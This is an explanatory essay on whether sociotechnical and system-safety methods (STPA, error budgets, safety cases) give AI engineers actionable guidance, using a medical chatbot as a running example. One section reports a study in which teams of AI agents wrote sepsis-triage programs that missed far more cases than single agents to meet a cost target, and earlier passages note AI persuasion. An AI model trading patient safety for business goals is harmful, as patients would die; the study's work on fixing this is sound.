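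Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that a test can predict behaviour outside it. After finding that AI changed opinions more than human experts did, they had AI compete with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise real donations for Save the Children. The AI was nearly three times as effective, so its advantage in changing opinions extended to getting people to give money, although the researchers had still arranged the conversations.

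Even so, opinions aren't a reliable guide to action in general. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI had large effects on signing petitions. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Someone who ranked persuasion strategies by how far they shifted opinions could easily pick the wrong one for getting signatures, or overlook the one most worth guarding against.

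## Does the sociotechnical view tell engineers what to do?

Studies of AI in use can uncover a problem without showing how to fix it. An engineer who learns that patients don't tell a chatbot their most important symptom still has to decide whether to change the chatbot, the instructions around it or nothing. Critics complain that sociotechnical writers seldom help with such decisions.

A writer on an online forum about AI risk proposed treating every element of the sociotechnical system as a possible place to control the risk from advanced AI. One reader thought the idea might be important, but summed up the long post as "Someone will have to do something" and asked what. The reader found nothing concrete in it except a few sentences about a chair. The writer took the criticism well and promised a follow-up with more examples of controls.

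The post had a better example, which the reader overlooked. To reduce car accidents, societies combine driver training, road rules, licensing, better roads and vehicle standards. Someone is responsible for each of these, and an inspector can check whether a car meets the standard. The post gave no comparable list of measures for AI.

Actionable advice names an action, someone to take it and a way to tell whether it worked. "Improve the safety culture" does none of these. An example that does all three is "The chatbot team should make the chatbot ask about chest pain, then count how many test patients mention it."

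### Why developers seldom used the older methods

This complaint is older than AI safety. The coal studies inspired methods for designing workplaces and computer systems, and some had definite steps. In the early 1980s, Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School developed one called ETHICS. A team using it diagnosed what an organisation needed for efficiency and for job satisfaction, and set objectives for both. The team then compared several designs against both sets of objectives, built the best one, and evaluated it after people had got used to it.

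Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville write in a 2011 review that sociotechnical approaches "are not widely practised", even though people widely accept that they produce better systems. Baxter lists reasons in a handbook chapter, *Socio-technical Systems*, and several support the critics. People had no agreed criteria for success, partly because the social side of a system is hard to evaluate. The methods were better at analysing a finished system than at helping anyone build one. They also gave little help with choosing whom to consult or deciding where to draw the system boundary.

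Other reasons on the list are unrelated to vagueness. Some people thought the methods' humanistic values were incompatible with those of managers. The methods also became less popular in the late 1980s, when companies turned to lean production and to redesigning their business processes. Clear procedures can also fall out of use for reasons like these, so low adoption is only weak evidence that the methods lacked substance.

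In their review, Baxter and Sommerville proposed a new framework with two main kinds of activity, "sensitisation and awareness" and "constructive engagement". The forum reader could ask the same question about these names. Baxter and Sommerville also left later researchers to work out how to apply sociotechnical approaches cost-effectively.

A more recent paper, *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (2025), describes sociotechnical theory as widely applied and, oddly, cites Baxter and Sommerville's review in support. It also credits expert facilitators with making the theory usable on hard problems, which is little help to an engineer who doesn't have one.

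### Fifteen proposals

The research agenda by Curtis and colleagues contains 15 proposals, detailed enough for the three-part test. They often don't specify who should act, so the middle column lists the people who most plausibly could. An asterisk marks ordinary technical work, which AI engineers might well do without any sociotechnical theory.

| Proposal | Who could act | How they would know it worked |
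|---|---|---|
| Combine many people's preferences | Researchers | No standard given |
| Design liability rules | Legislators, courts | No standard given |
| Run experiments on public deliberation | Researchers | Comparison against criteria still to be chosen |
| Design transnational governance | Unclear | Pilots, but no standard given |
| Require feedback from affected groups before release | Regulators | No standard given |
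| Support whistleblowers | Legislators, funders | No standard given |
| Design safer architectures* | Engineers | Proof that each solution meets its specification |
| Make models easier to interpret* | Engineers | Whether people predict the model's behaviour better |
| Study AI accidents in context | Investigators | No standard given |
| Educate the public about AI | Unclear | No standard given |
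| Develop evaluations of models* | Developers, auditors | No standard given for the evaluations themselves |
| Test reward models* | Engineers | Whether scores stay the same when only the wording changes |
| Survey users about harm | Survey researchers | Changes in the harm users report |
| Build tools against polarisation | Developers | No standard given |
| Prevent manipulation by AI | Researchers | Comparison with a baseline still to be defined |

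Four proposals include a definite way to tell whether they worked, and three of those are ordinary technical work. For example, Curtis and colleagues suggest checking that a *reward model* gives the same score to two texts that differ in wording but mean the same thing. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, as a stand-in for people's preferences. An engineer could run the check without knowing about the sociotechnical view.

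The sociotechnical view does add something to interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its outputs. Curtis and colleagues want researchers to measure whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, or whether a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Without such a measure, an engineer might be satisfied with an accurate explanation that no user understands.

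The fourth proposal is to extend a survey in which the Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks a representative sample of Americans about good and bad experiences online. In autumn 2023, 18 percent said they had used a large language model, up from about 10 percent that spring, and few reported harm. Repeating the survey can show whether harm is becoming more common, though not which company's decision caused it.

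Most of the remaining proposals fail only on the last part of the test. Someone could already set up a legal defence fund for whistleblowers, for example, but Curtis and colleagues say it is still unclear which kinds of support would help most. A research agenda is supposed to leave such questions open, so this is not a serious flaw. Curtis and colleagues also left out ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured, and some of those may have been the easiest to act on. Still, the list supports a narrower form of the critics' complaint, because its most definite advice is not distinctively sociotechnical.

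### Lessons from disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and three colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not yet learned. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, constantly rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they push responsibility onto operators and users.

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor outweighed their warnings. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. At Silicon Valley Bank, a test by the risk department showed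 that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

These lessons are diagnoses, and knowing that her industry is always in a rush gives an engineer little to act on. The remedies are more specific. One is to give people the job of questioning safety claims. Kroll and colleagues point out that experiments with an appointed devil's advocate have found limited effects when the dissent isn't genuine. They conclude that a critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. They add that being allowed to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. A chatbot company could follow this advice by committing in writing, before any testing, not to release a model that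 misses more than one stroke in 50.

They also recommend the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This gives people permission to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. Another remedy is traceability, which means keeping records that link a system's behaviour to requirements and decisions, so that investigators can later work out why it entered a dangerous state. An engineer can do both, but it is less clear how she would know they had worked. Kroll and colleagues concede that little research has examined whether the popular forms of AI documentation improve safety.

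They also insist that such practices work only within a safety culture, and that nobody can simply install one. That may well be true, but if premortems fail to prevent accidents, a defender can always blame the culture, as chemical companies could blame an "ineffective" management system.

Their best example comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running practise *site reliability engineering*, and their central tool is the *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure. If a service promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is

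30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

of downtime. Once the service has used up those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features. Managers can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately costly and requires a written review afterwards. This passes the whole test, since everyone knows who may stop a launch, when, and what number should improve.

A health service could try the same with its chatbot, allowing a certain number of missed urgent cases and freezing changes once it reaches the limit. But a website's engineers notice an outage within minutes, whereas the health service may learn of a missed stroke weeks later or never. Kroll and colleagues also note that error budgets accept a "right amount" of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid defined losses altogether. The budget also works because leaders committed to it in advance, which was easier when downtime also hurt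 the business.

### Questions, a simulation and a recipe

Defenders have tried to make the sociotechnical view usable. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a two-page guide for policymakers, Chen and Metcalf tell readers to ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved. They give three recommendations for each question.

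Some of the nine recommendations are quite definite. Legislators could require that people be able to appeal to a human when an algorithm fails them, or ban AI from decisions about public benefits however accurate it is. Others need more work before anyone could apply them. Chen and Metcalf want governments to stop using AI that has not demonstrated "real-world effectiveness", but do not say how effective a system must be. A ministry whose system helps 53 of 100 patients could claim to have met the standard. The guide is also not written for engineers and offers them little.

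Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues wrote *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) for people who build products. They recommend *system dynamics*, a method from the 1950s for simulating how a system changes when its effects feed back on their causes. In their lending example, borrowers who repay improve their credit scores and can get more loans, and defaulting does the opposite.

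The modeller treats the number of borrowers, *O*, as a stock that rises and falls like water in a bath:

*O*(*t*) = *O*(0) + ∫ (*r* − *p* − *f*) d*t*

The integral runs from time 0 to *t*. Here *r* is the number of people who receive loans each year, *p* the number who pay them off, and *f* the number who default. The model sets *p* = *O* × *x* / *y*, where *x* is the probability of repaying and *y* is the average length of a loan. A group of 1,000 borrowers on five-year loans pays off 160 loans a year if its repayment probability is 0.8, and 120 if it is 0.6.

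Martin and colleagues simulated these two groups over 20 years and changed the lender's policy in year 10, either halving the credit score it required or giving longer loans to people with low scores. Both policies raised the lender's profits by practically the same amount. But halving the required score widened the gap in credit scores between the groups and left the weaker group worse off, because more of its members borrowed and then defaulted. Longer loans raised the average score of both groups. An engineer who looked only at profit would have had no reason to prefer either policy.

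These results come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real borrowers. In the model, longer loans spread out the defaults and give people more years of payments in which to build up a score, without changing anyone's probability of repaying. Real borrowers might also pay more total interest, which an average credit score wouldn't show. Martin and colleagues ask whether a modeller should track credit scores or people's financial well-being, and recommend settling such questions with the people affected.

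Martin and colleagues' method also gives modellers a way to decide where to draw the system boundary. They graph the trend that worries them and the trend they want, then include whatever they need to explain the difference. The aim is to model a problem, not the whole system. A product team using the method would hold sessions with affected people before choosing any data, and put the resulting diagram into the product's requirements. The simulation then makes predictions that later data could contradict. Martin and colleagues warn that the method is slow to learn, and leave open how a company with customers worldwide could use it at scale.

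De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, return to the abstraction traps. The original remedies, such as including at least one social element in the model, left a designer to work out which element mattered. De Troya and colleagues define a *misabstraction* as a description that leaves out something critical about the setting and so causes trouble when people put the design to use. They look for misabstractions in four places, which are the algorithm, its day-to-day operation, the organisation and the surrounding rules. For each one, an analyst writes down

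1. where it occurs;
2. what the description left out;
3. how the designers' picture therefore differs from the real setting;
4. what the finished system will be unable to do;
5. what harm or friction may follow.

They tried this on a tender from the Dutch public employment agency, which wanted a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. The tender claimed the system would improve the quality of matches, but set no measure of quality and no minimum. It let caseworkers send feedback about matches to the supplier, but did not make clear whether they would be able to see why the system had suggested a match. It described no way for jobseekers to complain about the system. It covered privacy law and security incidents in detail, but did not mention the law against discrimination.

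An official could use this advice by adding four clauses to the tender, which the supplier's engineers would then have to meet. For instance, a clause might require that caseworkers judge at least 80 percent of a sample of matches suitable, with no age group below 75 percent, and anyone could check the result.

De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the case has limits. Nobody had built the system yet, so the analysis can't show that the omissions would have caused harm. The agency may already have had a complaints office. De Troya and colleagues also don't promise that their recipe will reveal everything important. An experienced procurement lawyer might have spotted the missing quality standard without it, but perhaps not that caseworkers needed to understand a match before they could criticise it.

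### Naming a safety lead

The best evidence that an idea about organisations can guide engineers comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a group of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent running the same model. They suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. In the 1960s, psychologists described this in bystanders at emergencies.

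In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents knew that they had a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal meant treating at least 27, for an average cost of

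(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

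They then tried to close the gap by reorganising the team. Having agents review one another's work did not help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. It worked better to name one programmer as *safety lead*, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. The manager could also write a *safety document* before dividing up the work, stating what the whole system had to achieve. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

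The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team and allowing for differences between models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain remaining |
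|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The gain from the group chat could be due to chance, but the other gains are statistically significant. The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing removes most of the lead's advantage, so the lead apparently helps by making sure that somebody does these things. The same controls hardly change the document's advantage, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document makes each programmer more cautious.

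This explanation is less certain than the finding that the lead helped. The researchers chose which teams had a lead but not which teams tested their programs, and the teams that tested may have differed in other ways. Another AI model, which had been given each program's result, judged from the transcripts what the agents had done. It was instructed to quote evidence for every judgement, but seeing the results could still have biased its judgements against bad runs.

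In a second task, agents built a program that recommends news articles, and many of the most popular articles were misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task. The lead and document together almost closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility explained these results less well than it had the sepsis results. When agents wrote consulting proposals, which another model scored for ethics, an independent ethics lead raised the score of a team of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's.

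A higher safety score in these tasks means a worse business score. The lead mainly shifted the team's priorities towards those of a single agent, which Srinivasan and colleagues treat as the right ones, rather than making the team more skilful. Few people would object to this shift when the alternative is untreated sepsis, but other trade-offs may be less clear. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

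Even so, this advice passes every part of the test. The engineer who sets up the agents adds a role and a document, runs the team 30 times with and without them, and counts the cases caught. The comparison also ruled out some plausible alternatives, such as "Safety is everyone's responsibility", which failed on the sepsis task. Kroll and colleagues' advice to give critics real authority looks better given these results, although the lead differed from the reviewers in more than authority.

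A critic could object that this is ordinary engineering, since the "organisation" consists of prompts. But the idea for the experiment came from research on bystanders and on the Challenger launch, and a test of a single agent would not have revealed the problem. The experiment doesn't show that a safety lead would help a team of people as much, since people have careers to protect and may resent a colleague who rewrites their work.

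### Advice for managers and regulators

Much sociotechnical advice gives engineers nothing to do because it is meant for someone else, which isn't a fault in itself. For example, some of the chatbot's patients stay away from hospital because of the bill, which only the insurer can change. The test of advice for the insurer should be whether the insurer could use it.

Engineers sometimes know what to do but lack the power to do it. Those who warned against launching Challenger, for example, could not stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about AI when they ask what use a test for bias is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. Better guidance for engineers would achieve very little at such a company.

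But advice for other people can also excuse engineers and their employers from responsibility. Until the 1960s, the American car industry promoted safety through the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement. Education and enforcement were aimed at drivers, and "engineering" meant the design of roads. Each part gave somebody something to do, but none applied to carmakers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the campaigner Ralph Nader drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people inside a crashing car hit the car itself. Carmakers could address this by fitting seat belts.

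The critics are therefore right to object when sociotechnical advice leads people to overlook a harm that an engineer could have prevented, but not all advice for managers and regulators is a failure, because some of it later becomes a requirement for engineers. If the Dutch employment agency added a right to complain to its tender, the supplier's engineers would have to record why the system suggested each job, and the agency would have to train staff to read those records. Before the launch, the agency could file 20 invented complaints and count how many reached someone able to correct the mistake.

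## Can system-safety engineering turn the idea into a procedure?

Engineers of aircraft and power stations also have to prevent accidents that depend on people and rules as well as machines. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an account of how such accidents happen. The procedure based on it sets out what an analyst should write down at each step, the kind of guidance critics say the sociotechnical view lacks.

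### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the state's ferries move with their engines off, so when the ferries docked, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, ask which part of the car had failed. No part had failed, just as every part of the Mars Polar Lander met its specification.

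Older methods of analysis focus on failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) lists how each part could fail and what would follow. *Fault tree analysis* starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas accept that such methods suit machines whose parts behave the same together as they do alone, but think the methods work much less well for systems full of software. The ferry case may make this argument look slightly stronger than it is. A careful analyst could have listed "disables the car when nobody is stealing it" as a way for the device to fail, though she would still have had to recognize that this could happen on a ferry.

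Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* is a person, organisation or device that keeps a process within limits, as a pilot does with an aircraft. It acts on the process, receives *feedback* about the result, and chooses its next action using a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. An accident happens when control is inadequate, for example because feedback never arrived and the process model is wrong.

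At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce the dip. Without that feedback, pilots pressed the brakes harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to change the software, rather than buy stronger pedals or train the pilots to be gentler. Leveson's model more often leads to repairs like this, whereas Perrow's normal accident theory led him to recommend abandoning some technologies.

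### The chatbot, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the model to a system before it has an accident. Suppose a health service uses it on the chatbot that advises patients. The analyst starts with *losses*, which are outcomes that the people involved refuse to accept:

- L1: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
- L2: the emergency department loses time to people who don't need it.
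- L3: an outsider learns a patient's medical details.

Next the analyst lists the hazards that would lead to these losses if the surrounding conditions were as bad as possible:

- H1: a patient who needs urgent care doesn't get it in time (L1).
- H2: a patient who doesn't need the hospital goes there (L2).
- H3: a patient's details reach someone who isn't treating her (L3).

The list of hazards does not include "the model gives a wrong answer". Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a faulty part at this stage, because a faulty part is only one cause of a hazard and naming it makes the other causes easy to overlook.

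The analyst also has to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas suggest including whatever the designers have some control over. The health service runs the hospital and can set terms for the chatbot's developer, so both are inside the boundary. It can't change what insurers charge, so patients' fear of the bill is outside it, but the analyst still has to assume that some patients will be afraid.

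The second step is to record who controls whom, and with what feedback. Analysts usually draw a diagram, but a table will do here.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Health service managers | Approve the chatbot and its updates | Test scores, complaints |
| Developer | Trains the model, designs the screens | Results on written cases, records of conversations |
| Chatbot | Advises the patient where to go | What she types |
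| Patient | Goes to hospital or stays at home | How she feels |
| Emergency nurse | Decides how soon a doctor sees her | What she says, what an examination shows |

Control, in this sense, still leaves the patient free to ignore the chatbot. As the table shows, the nurse knows who arrived and the chatbot's records list whom it sent, but nobody receives both pieces of information. In the earlier example, 47 of 100 urgent patients never got to hospital, and the managers would hear of it only if somebody complained.

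The analyst then asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. For the advice "go to hospital now", the answers might be these:

| How the advice could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The chatbot tells a patient having a heart attack to rest | H1 |
| It is wrong | A patient with a pulled muscle gets it, or a stroke patient gets the address of a clinic without a scanner | H2, H1 |
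| It comes at the wrong time | It follows twelve other questions, and the patient has closed the app | H1 |
| It stops too soon | The chatbot withdraws it when the patient says the pain has eased | H1 |
| It continues too long | A doctor has sent the patient home, but the chatbot keeps telling her to go back | H2 |

Leveson and Thomas count the last two rows as one type, which makes four, and say that these four are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action fits somewhere in the table. The analyst may still miss examples, and somebody who has never seen a patient change her story may leave the fourth row empty.

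The analyst then looks for causes. The advice may be missing because the patient never mentioned the decisive symptom, because the model misjudged a symptom she did mention, or because an update changed the model after its tests. The analyst also asks how good advice could fail, for example because a patient reads it and stays at home.

Finally, these causes become requirements. An engineer can act on each of the following because it has an owner and a test.

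| Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Model:** when a conversation contains the decisive symptom, advise hospital in at least 98 percent of urgent cases, even if the patient later says she feels better | Developer's head of training | After every update, run 1,000 urgent cases, half of them with a later message that the pain has eased, and allow at most 20 misses |
| **Interface:** ask about chest pain, breathing and sudden weakness before telling anyone to wait | Developer's product designer | Have 100 volunteers act out urgent cases in their own words; at least 90 must report the decisive symptom |
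| **Hospital:** phone any patient whom the chatbot sent and who hasn't arrived within an hour | Head of the emergency department | Send 20 invented referrals at random hours, including nights; staff must phone at least 19 |
| **Managers:** each month, count patients who died or needed emergency admission within three days of advice to wait, and suspend the chatbot above an agreed number | Medical director | Give the managers an invented month that exceeds the number and see whether they suspend it |

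Suppose the phone calls bring in half of the patients who would otherwise ignore the advice, so that 90 percent go instead of 80. The number who get urgent care is then

100 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 79,

compared with 53 before. But the hospital and the managers now need records from the chatbot, which makes H3 more likely, so the analyst has to go round again. She might decide that the hospital should receive only a name, a phone number and an expected time of arrival.

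The figures of 98 and 90 percent did not come from the procedure. Someone still has to decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable, and Dobbe and colleagues want patients and doctors to discuss hard choices like this one.

### Does it find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found, along with many more, and took much less time and money. In some cases, they say, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Using analysts who don't know about the accident is a fair way to test the methods, but the handbook gives no details and refers readers to presentations at STPA's own workshops.

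Independent comparisons are less one-sided. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in three methods and divided them into three groups. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or aircraft collision-warning equipment. The researchers pooled the software safety requirements the groups found and calculated the share found with each method.

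| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time, in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Groups using STPA found about a third more requirements than groups using FMEA and took about a quarter longer, so they found slightly more per minute. Students thought the three methods were about equally easy to understand and use. Each session was limited to two hours, though, and the STPA groups used nearly all of that time, so they might have needed longer to finish. Each method also had only three group sessions. Requirements counted if a group wrote them down, whether or not they would have prevented an accident.

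In a second comparison, STPA had hardly any advantage. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes a car automatically when the driver ignores a warning. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Of the 30 distinct hazards, both methods found 13, only FMEA found 8, and only STPA found 9.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do, although the claim concerns causes and the study counted hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing messages between parts. It was also the only method to find hazards involving interaction between components that the other method missed. But FMEA identified as many software hazards as STPA, which one would not expect from Leveson's argument. Neither method found a hazard due to human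 error, perhaps because the driver has so little to do. The chatbot depends on what patients type and do, so the methods may compare differently on it than on a braking system.

Researchers in other fields have also recommended using more than one method. In *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021), two teams independently analysed a planned autonomous ship, one with an extended form of STPA and the other with a method that traces uncontrolled flows of information and energy. They then proposed combining the two methods. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), about an AI tool for people who work near possible hydrogen leaks, also describes STPA as a complement to traditional techniques.

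### Trying it on AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and delivers it automatically, and an image generator of the kind artists use to plan videos.

Their analysis of the sepsis alert shows what a diagram of control can add. If a hospital offers the alert as advice, the doctor decides how to use the software. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alert, the software limits what they may do, even though its code and accuracy are the same. Rismani and colleagues also identified the hazard of a doctor misunderstanding an alert and misdiagnosing the baby. An audit of the model's accuracy could miss this hazard even if the results were good.

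For the image generators, they traced some hazards to the way companies work. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, and have no way to report problems to that group. An analyst responsible for safety requirements may not have time to review the data before launch. These findings lead to specific changes, such as requiring someone to approve the data first.

Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience to write PHASE, a guideline that adapts STPA. Analysts using it consider losses such as privacy or justice as well as injury and damage. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking the ethics of AI systems, similarly uses STPA with losses that include fairness and reputation. Analysts using PHASE also examine what happens when a model changes after release but its safeguards don't, which they would rarely need to do for an aircraft brake.

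The three cases show that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that it works better than other methods. The lead author carried out the analyses, her colleagues reviewed them, and she checked the hazards with experts and against the literature. The researchers did not try another method on the same systems or count how many of the hazards later occurred. PHASE also describes requirements only briefly and says that developing them is beyond its scope, although that step matters most to an engineer.

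Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, looked instead at what companies already do. In late 2021 and early 2022, they asked people who build and manage machine-learning models in the financial industry to draw the main steps of their work. The resulting map runs from experiments through deployment to operation, where staff monitor the model and may retrain it if its performance drops. It mostly covers the model and its technical measurements, and shows little about the people who use its predictions to make decisions or the results of those decisions.

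Dobbe and Wolters then collected weaknesses from the research literature, grouped them under eight headings, and checked the headings in interviews about two real applications. They based guidelines for companies on system safety but did not test them. The companies all used the same outside firm to set up this work, so the groupings may reflect that firm's habits. Dobbe helped write both studies, so neither gives an outsider's view of how useful the approach is.

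Few AI developers use STPA, however useful it may be. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner note that industry has over 100 safety analysis techniques and that analysts regularly apply only a few, most commonly FMEA and fault trees. An engineer who knows those methods would need a good reason to learn another. Rismani and colleagues point to the time and expertise that STPA takes. They met the insulin researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image generators they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They add that companies often lack the incentives and staff for existing ethics tools and would probably lack them for STPA too. They infer the point about STPA from research on other tools, not from asking companies why they had turned it down.

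They also think STPA could help a company build a safety culture, but that a company won't pay for the analysis unless it already values safety. Kroll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the lessons of past disasters. A regulator or a large customer could demand the analysis from a company that doesn't yet value safety, but the company might then rush it.

### What the procedure leaves to the analyst

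Two analysts can follow the same steps and produce different results, because each decides which losses to include and whose account of the system to believe. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the method is flexible enough for an analyst to leave out social causes as well as include them. They recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They also point out that a written list of losses makes an omission easier to challenge. If the health service had left out L3, for instance, a patients' group could see from the list that privacy was missing.

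Analysts also still have to choose the system's boundary. The rule of including whatever the designers control is more helpful than "consider the whole system", but what it includes depends on who commissions the analysis. If the chatbot's developer commissioned it, the hospital would be outside the boundary and the requirement to phone missing patients would probably disappear. If a government did, the analysis would include insurance rules, and a fifth requirement might abolish the bill for anyone the chatbot sends. Each analysis could be correct and still omit the cheapest way to save lives.

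Rismani and colleagues mention as a further limit that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback. This suits a pilot and an autopilot better than a patient and her husband deciding together whether to go to hospital for her chest pain.

STPA also yields no probabilities, by design. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random as metal parts do, so a calculated failure rate may mean little. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. STPA therefore assumes the worst case, and analysts must keep a hazard in the analysis even if it seems unlikely or a safeguard exists.

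This caution is a drawback when money is short. For the chatbot, STPA lists "the patient doesn't mention the symptom" and "the model misjudges the symptom" side by side. In the earlier example, the first problem affected 30 of the 100 urgent patients and the second only 3 or 4. Leveson and Thomas suggest setting priorities by ranking the losses, but both causes lead to the same loss, so the health service would need data on real patients to know that it should start with the interface.

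FMEA at least makes analysts try to rank failures. In Sulaman and colleagues' version, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiply the scores. The result can look more exact than the guesses behind it. With an AI model, though, a developer can measure how often failures occur instead of guessing. Testing the chatbot on a thousand written cases would give its error rate, at least for patients who describe their symptoms fully. The health service could use STPA to find the causes, then measure how often each occurs.

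### Safety cases for AI

A list of requirements doesn't show that anyone has met them, so companies in several industries gather the evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently included safety cases in their plans for managing the risks of advanced AI.

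In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) judge this work by the standards of the older industries. They call the new documents "alignment safety cases" and think they use the method's name but too little of its substance. Most of these documents focus on the decision to release a model, and their evidence that the model is safe is that tests found no dangerous behaviour. A traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use.

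Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but to call an aircraft safe they also need a long record of design decisions that made a crash less likely. For an AI model, such a record might include what the developer removed from the training data and why managers chose a design whose reasoning is easier to inspect.

Feakins and colleagues also find weaknesses in the arguments. One published example attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence proves the claim. Another paper implies that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable models. They suggest that the reverse may be true, because the people around a powerful and poorly understood model have more to prevent. This is close to the sociotechnical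 view, but it comes from a field with decades of practice in checking such arguments.

A defender of the newer work could reply that some of it deliberately covers only the release decision, and that a narrow argument can still be sound. This is partly right, because good tests are useful evidence however the developer built the model. But tests cover only the hazards somebody thought of, and a developer who looks for hazards just before release has few easy ways left to remove them.

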